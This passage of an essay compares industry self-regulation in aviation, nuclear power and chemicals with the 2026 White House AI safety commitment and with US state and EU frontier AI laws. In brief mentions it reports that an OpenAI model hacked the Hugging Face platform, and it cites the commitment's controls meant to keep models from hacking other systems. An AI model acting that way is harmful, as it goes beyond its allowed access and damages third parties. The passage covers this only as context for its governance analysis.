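- In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because bolts were missing. The FAA sent more inspectors to Boeing's factories and limited production of the aircraft to 38 a month.
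- In 2025 it renewed the unit's authority for three years, until 2028. That September it let Boeing issue final certificates for the 737 MAX and 787 again, in alternate weeks with the FAA.

These changes have made the unit more independent, but not fully independent. An expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing could still punish the unit's members through their pay or by choosing them for lay-offs. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for several violations. It alleged that in one case a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the unit to approve a 737 MAX that did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. Two weeks later, the FAA returned some of the certification work to Boeing.

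The FAA could hardly shut down Boeing, one of the world's two main makers of large airliners, so the agency's harshest penalty is not very credible. The production limit was more useful because it cost Boeing money every month without threatening to put it out of business.

### Which differences explain the results?

The table compares the arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who checks | What a failing company risks | Result |
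|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before certification | The company itself | Embarrassment in front of other executives | No fall in pollution, perhaps fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care with certification | Outside auditors of management systems | Losing its certificate | No clear further improvement |
| INPO | Industry inspectors, alongside a government regulator | Higher premiums, pressure on its board, a shutdown | More reliable plants, cause uncertain |
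| Boeing before the crashes | Mostly its own employees, for the regulator | Delay or loss of certification | Two fatal crashes |

King and Lenox concluded that industries may need penalties from "informed outsiders". INPO fits this idea fairly well, because its inspectors know the plants and the NRC can close them. Boeing fits too, because the FAA had the power to act but relied on Boeing to tell it when. Certification did not improve Responsible Care, which also fits if the auditors learned about procedures but not pollution.

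But penalties can't be the whole explanation. If Responsible Care did reduce accidents, it did so with the same members and the same lack of penalties as when it failed to reduce pollution. Companies benefit from preventing accidents, and outsiders notice an explosion more easily than a slow chemical leak into a river. INPO had both advantages as well as strong penalties, so we can't tell from its success which of the three an industry could do without.

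INPO also had every nuclear utility as a member, while Responsible Care covered only about a tenth of the chemical companies that King and Lenox studied. Its members could not discipline the other companies, whose accidents might still damage the whole industry's reputation.

### A test now under way

New nuclear companies may soon let researchers compare INPO members with non-members, which INPO's history has not allowed. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Some of the others were considering it, but an adviser to one said it was too early to commit to rules designed for large plants. If some companies stay out, researchers could compare how often the two groups have unplanned shutdowns or failures of safety equipment. The comparison would be imperfect, because careful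 companies may be more likely to join.

The NRC plans to inspect existing plants less often. In its conference session *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026), chairman Ho Nieh linked the changes in oversight to the industry's strong performance and INPO's work. Nieh told Camacho that INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He may be right, but plants achieved their record under both organisations, so the record doesn't show that INPO can maintain it with less NRC inspection.

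The NRC could test whether INPO depends on frequent government inspections by choosing at random which plants get fewer inspections first. If those plants did as well as the others over several years, INPO would probably not need such frequent inspections. This would not show that INPO could manage without the NRC, because every plant would still know that the agency could close it.

A trial in the chemical industry could randomly assign plants to three groups. Every plant's emissions would be measured without warning, but the results would go only to the plant's own managers in one group, to executives at other companies in another, and to a regulator with the power to impose fines in the third. If emissions fell as much when only other executives saw the results as when the regulator did, peer pressure would be enough to protect outsiders, at least when somebody else does the measuring.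 If emissions fell only when the regulator saw the results, the industry would need a public authority to enforce its rules.

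## AI companies regulating themselves

On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed a joint commitment at the White House to check the safety of their most advanced AI systems. President Donald Trump told reporters that the companies understood "that they have to self-police". Badly controlled AI could harm many people outside the industry, so these companies resemble chemical makers and nuclear operators more than villagers sharing a pasture.

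The commitment is too new to have results, but the companies have made similar promises before. Enough is also public about their incentives to apply the earlier condition for keeping a rule, which compares the temptation to break it (g) with the chance of getting caught (p), the penalty (F) and the discounted value of future membership (v and δ).

### What the law already requires

A California law in force since January 2026 regulates developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They must publish their safety protocols and report critical safety incidents to the state, according to KPMG's *State AI safety laws*. Each large developer writes its own safety framework, and the state's attorney general can sue developers that don't follow theirs. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per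 violation.

This is close to Braithwaite's "enforced self-regulation", except that a company doesn't need California's approval for its framework. The company can rewrite the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027. Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The audits do not start until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state-level effort to regulate frontier AI*. The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual revenue.

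Congress has passed no comparable law, so an American company still largely decides how strict its framework is and whether to release a model that did badly in tests. Until 2028, it can also decide whether to hire an outside auditor.

### Four promises and no penalty

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its main terms. Each company promised to

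1. run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from hacking other systems,
2. give an internal team the power to check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems,
3. bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls,
4. have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and make sure that problems get fixed.

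The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The original document contained no deadlines. In early December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by the end of January 2027. They will also "aim" to hold the board committee's first review by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

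Trump called the AI developers' safety commitment "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, welcomed the commitment with reservations. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions unanswered. One argument for starting with self-regulation is that AI changes faster than Congress can legislate. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had helped make an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. The groundwater users of Los Angeles also began with modest steps and built on them.

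Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, is more critical. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), he objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The four promises do leave this open. For example, they do not specify which test results should stop a release or how much the auditor may see.

Wheeler wrote for another think tank, the Brookings Institution, which has not rejected industry standards altogether. When AI executives offered at a G7 meeting to help governments set standards, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting if governments and civil society took part and the resulting standards were enforceable. The main disagreement is therefore whether voluntary standards are enough.

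### How companies kept earlier promises

In 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would test their AI systems, protect them from theft and report publicly on what the systems could do. Others joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 of the companies on what they had disclosed about keeping these promises. The average score was just over half the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent. The average for protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to run a copy of the model, was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

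A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. The company may guard its model weights well but say little about how, because the details would help thieves. That reason doesn't apply when the promise was to publish something. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, an essay on a personal website, reports, for example, that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, although it had promised to report on its models publicly. Google published a card some weeks later.

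In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. It dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. Its revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training would not help anyone. The new policy commits Anthropic to regular public reports on risk, and separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

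Anthropic may be right that a pause by one company would achieve little. Ostrom's herder also loses if he keeps to the limit while his neighbour overgrazes. But a promise to pause matters most when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic dropped its promise partly because competition had increased that disadvantage. The change also shows a limit of California's law, which can hold a company to its framework but lets the company weaken the framework first.

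West Basin's groundwater users solved a similar problem with a contract that took effect only once the holders of 80 per cent of the water rights had signed. AI companies could in principle agree to pause on the same terms. However, competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that this may deter AI companies from cooperating on safety even when the benefits are clear.

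### The gain from cutting corners

The temptation, g, is large because the first company to release a better model can attract customers and investors. Trump said the race with China has no "second place", and companies that see their own competition that way have even more reason to hurry. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's staff raised security concerns months before one of its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Executives had reportedly called for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks.

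AI companies sometimes restrain themselves. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the White House meeting, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). No law is known to have required the halt, but the company was under intense public scrutiny after the hack, so this is weak evidence of what it would do under less scrutiny.

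OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted unusual legal structures partly to reduce the influence of profit on their decisions. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, limiting the first investors' returns to 100 times their investment and keeping the nonprofit's board in control.

The first major test of that control came in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The board had the legal power to remove him, but it needed the staff and money to keep the company running.

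Investors also put pressure on OpenAI's structure. The Japanese company SoftBank could have cut its planned investment by billions of dollars if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. OpenAI originally planned to end the nonprofit's control, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware helped to preserve it through discussions with the company. The arrangement OpenAI settled on in October 2025 let the nonprofit keep the power to appoint the for-profit company's directors, gave it about 26 per cent of the shares, and removed the cap on investors' returns.

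Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that can choose a majority of its board. The trustees own no shares in the company, so they don't get richer if it cuts corners. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause while the Trust was in place. The trustees may have agreed with the reasoning, so this doesn't show that the Trust failed, but it does suggest that removing personal profit leaves another temptation. People who believe their company is more careful than its rivals can think it should stay ahead for everyone's benefit, even if they gain nothing themselves.

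### Who would notice a breach?

The four promises only require each company to check itself and hire an auditor, although Trump said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Elon Musk has suggested that rivals test one another's models before release, which would be closer to how nuclear operators inspect one another's plants. But AI companies compete much more directly than nuclear operators do, so a tester could learn a rival's secrets or gain by exaggerating a fault.

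The outside auditors may be tempted to write lenient reports, as auditors in Gujarat did when polluting plants chose and paid them. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, argues that without rules for auditors, careful ones will lose business to those who skimp. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Both writers work for firms that sell such audits and could benefit from strict rules that keep out cheaper competitors, but their concern is reasonable given what happened in Gujarat. The six signatories could adopt part of the solution tested there by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors.

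Even an honest auditor may approve controls that are too weak. Under the commitment, auditors assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and weak controls can pass that test. Responsible Care's auditors also checked management systems, and researchers found no clear effect on pollution or accidents. To judge whether a company's controls are adequate, an auditor would need to test the models and have a standard for what counts as safe enough.

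Outsiders with more access would be more likely to find problems. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives that would require companies to let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed giving evaluators "employee-like access". *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes both proposals. In the same article, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that outside testers can find flaws but cannot change a company's behaviour unless the company is also required to fix them.

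Evaluators also depend on what employees tell them, which was at issue when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute its account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, although talking to METR was his job. The researchers also feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

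The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company has good reasons to control sensitive information, which could help hackers or competitors. But if other employees conclude that they could be fired for talking frankly to an evaluator, p falls even if these dismissals were justified.

California law gives some protection to employees who assess the most serious risks and report a danger to the authorities or to people in the company with the power to investigate it. Reports to a private evaluator are not covered. Illinois will add confidential reporting channels and protections for whistleblowers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Clear written rules about what staff may tell evaluators would make disputes like OpenAI's easier to judge.

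### What a company could lose

Suppose a company would gain $100 million by releasing a model without finishing its safety tests. A $1 million fine in California would not deter it, even if it were certain to get caught, unless the state found at least 100 separate violations. A European fine could be 3 per cent of annual revenue, or $900 million if the company's revenue were $30 billion. That would be enough to deter it if the chance of having to pay exceeded one in nine.

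The White House commitment carries no fine, but breaking a public promise can have legal consequences. Tech Policy Press' *Three reasons the White House AI commitments are a game changer* argued that the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the 2023 promises through its power against deceptive business practices, using the companies' own test records as evidence. This works best when the promise is specific, because it would be hard to prove that a company had deceived anyone about "robust" controls.

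People harmed by a model may also sue. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack, and Anthropic warns investors in its IPO prospectus about unpredictable legal claims. If courts make companies pay for the damage their models do, careful testing will become more profitable. Courts have not yet established how far companies are liable for what a model does on its own.

The threat of regulation gives companies a reason to regulate themselves only if doing so makes regulation less likely, and for AI companies self-regulation may make little difference. Trump opposes federal regulation, so companies may expect little of it even if they do nothing. They may also expect more state laws however well they behave, since Illinois passed its law despite strong opposition from his administration. If self-regulation lowered the chance of regulation only from 50 to 45 per cent, it would be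 worth at most 5 per cent of what regulation would cost.

Companies can also lobby for a law they prefer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a frontier developer's proposal to turn existing state laws into federal law and then override the states. That could strengthen enforcement where no state law applies, but it would remove the threat of stricter state rules if companies behaved badly.

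### A standards body modelled on Wall Street's

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led AI standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Rubio-Licht reports that by September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release.

FINRA is a private organisation funded by brokerage firms, but federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. It writes rules, inspects its members and can fine, suspend or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, has to approve most of its rules and can overturn its penalties.

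Compulsory membership makes v large because a broker that FINRA expels generally has to stop dealing with the public and could lose its whole business. An AI company that abandons the White House commitment can keep selling its models, so it risks little beyond its reputation and some goodwill in Washington. The weight a company gives to later years, δ, also matters. A company that expects to work with the same regulator for decades has more to lose than one that thinks the AI race will be over in two years.

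FINRA's powers have not always been enough. A 2009 internal review found that it had missed chances to uncover the financier Allen Stanford's huge fraud, despite credible warnings years earlier. An AI version of FINRA could also find it harder to expel members. FINRA can easily lose one of its thousands of members, but a body that depended on six companies for its money and expertise might hesitate to suspend one of them, just as the FAA could hardly shut down Boeing. Delaying a single model until the company fixed it would be a more credible penalty.

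Only a government could require AI companies to join a testing body, and Congress is deadlocked over AI. The companies could still set one up themselves and publish its results, which would raise p. Without legal backing, though, the body could not stop a company from leaving and releasing a model that had failed its tests.
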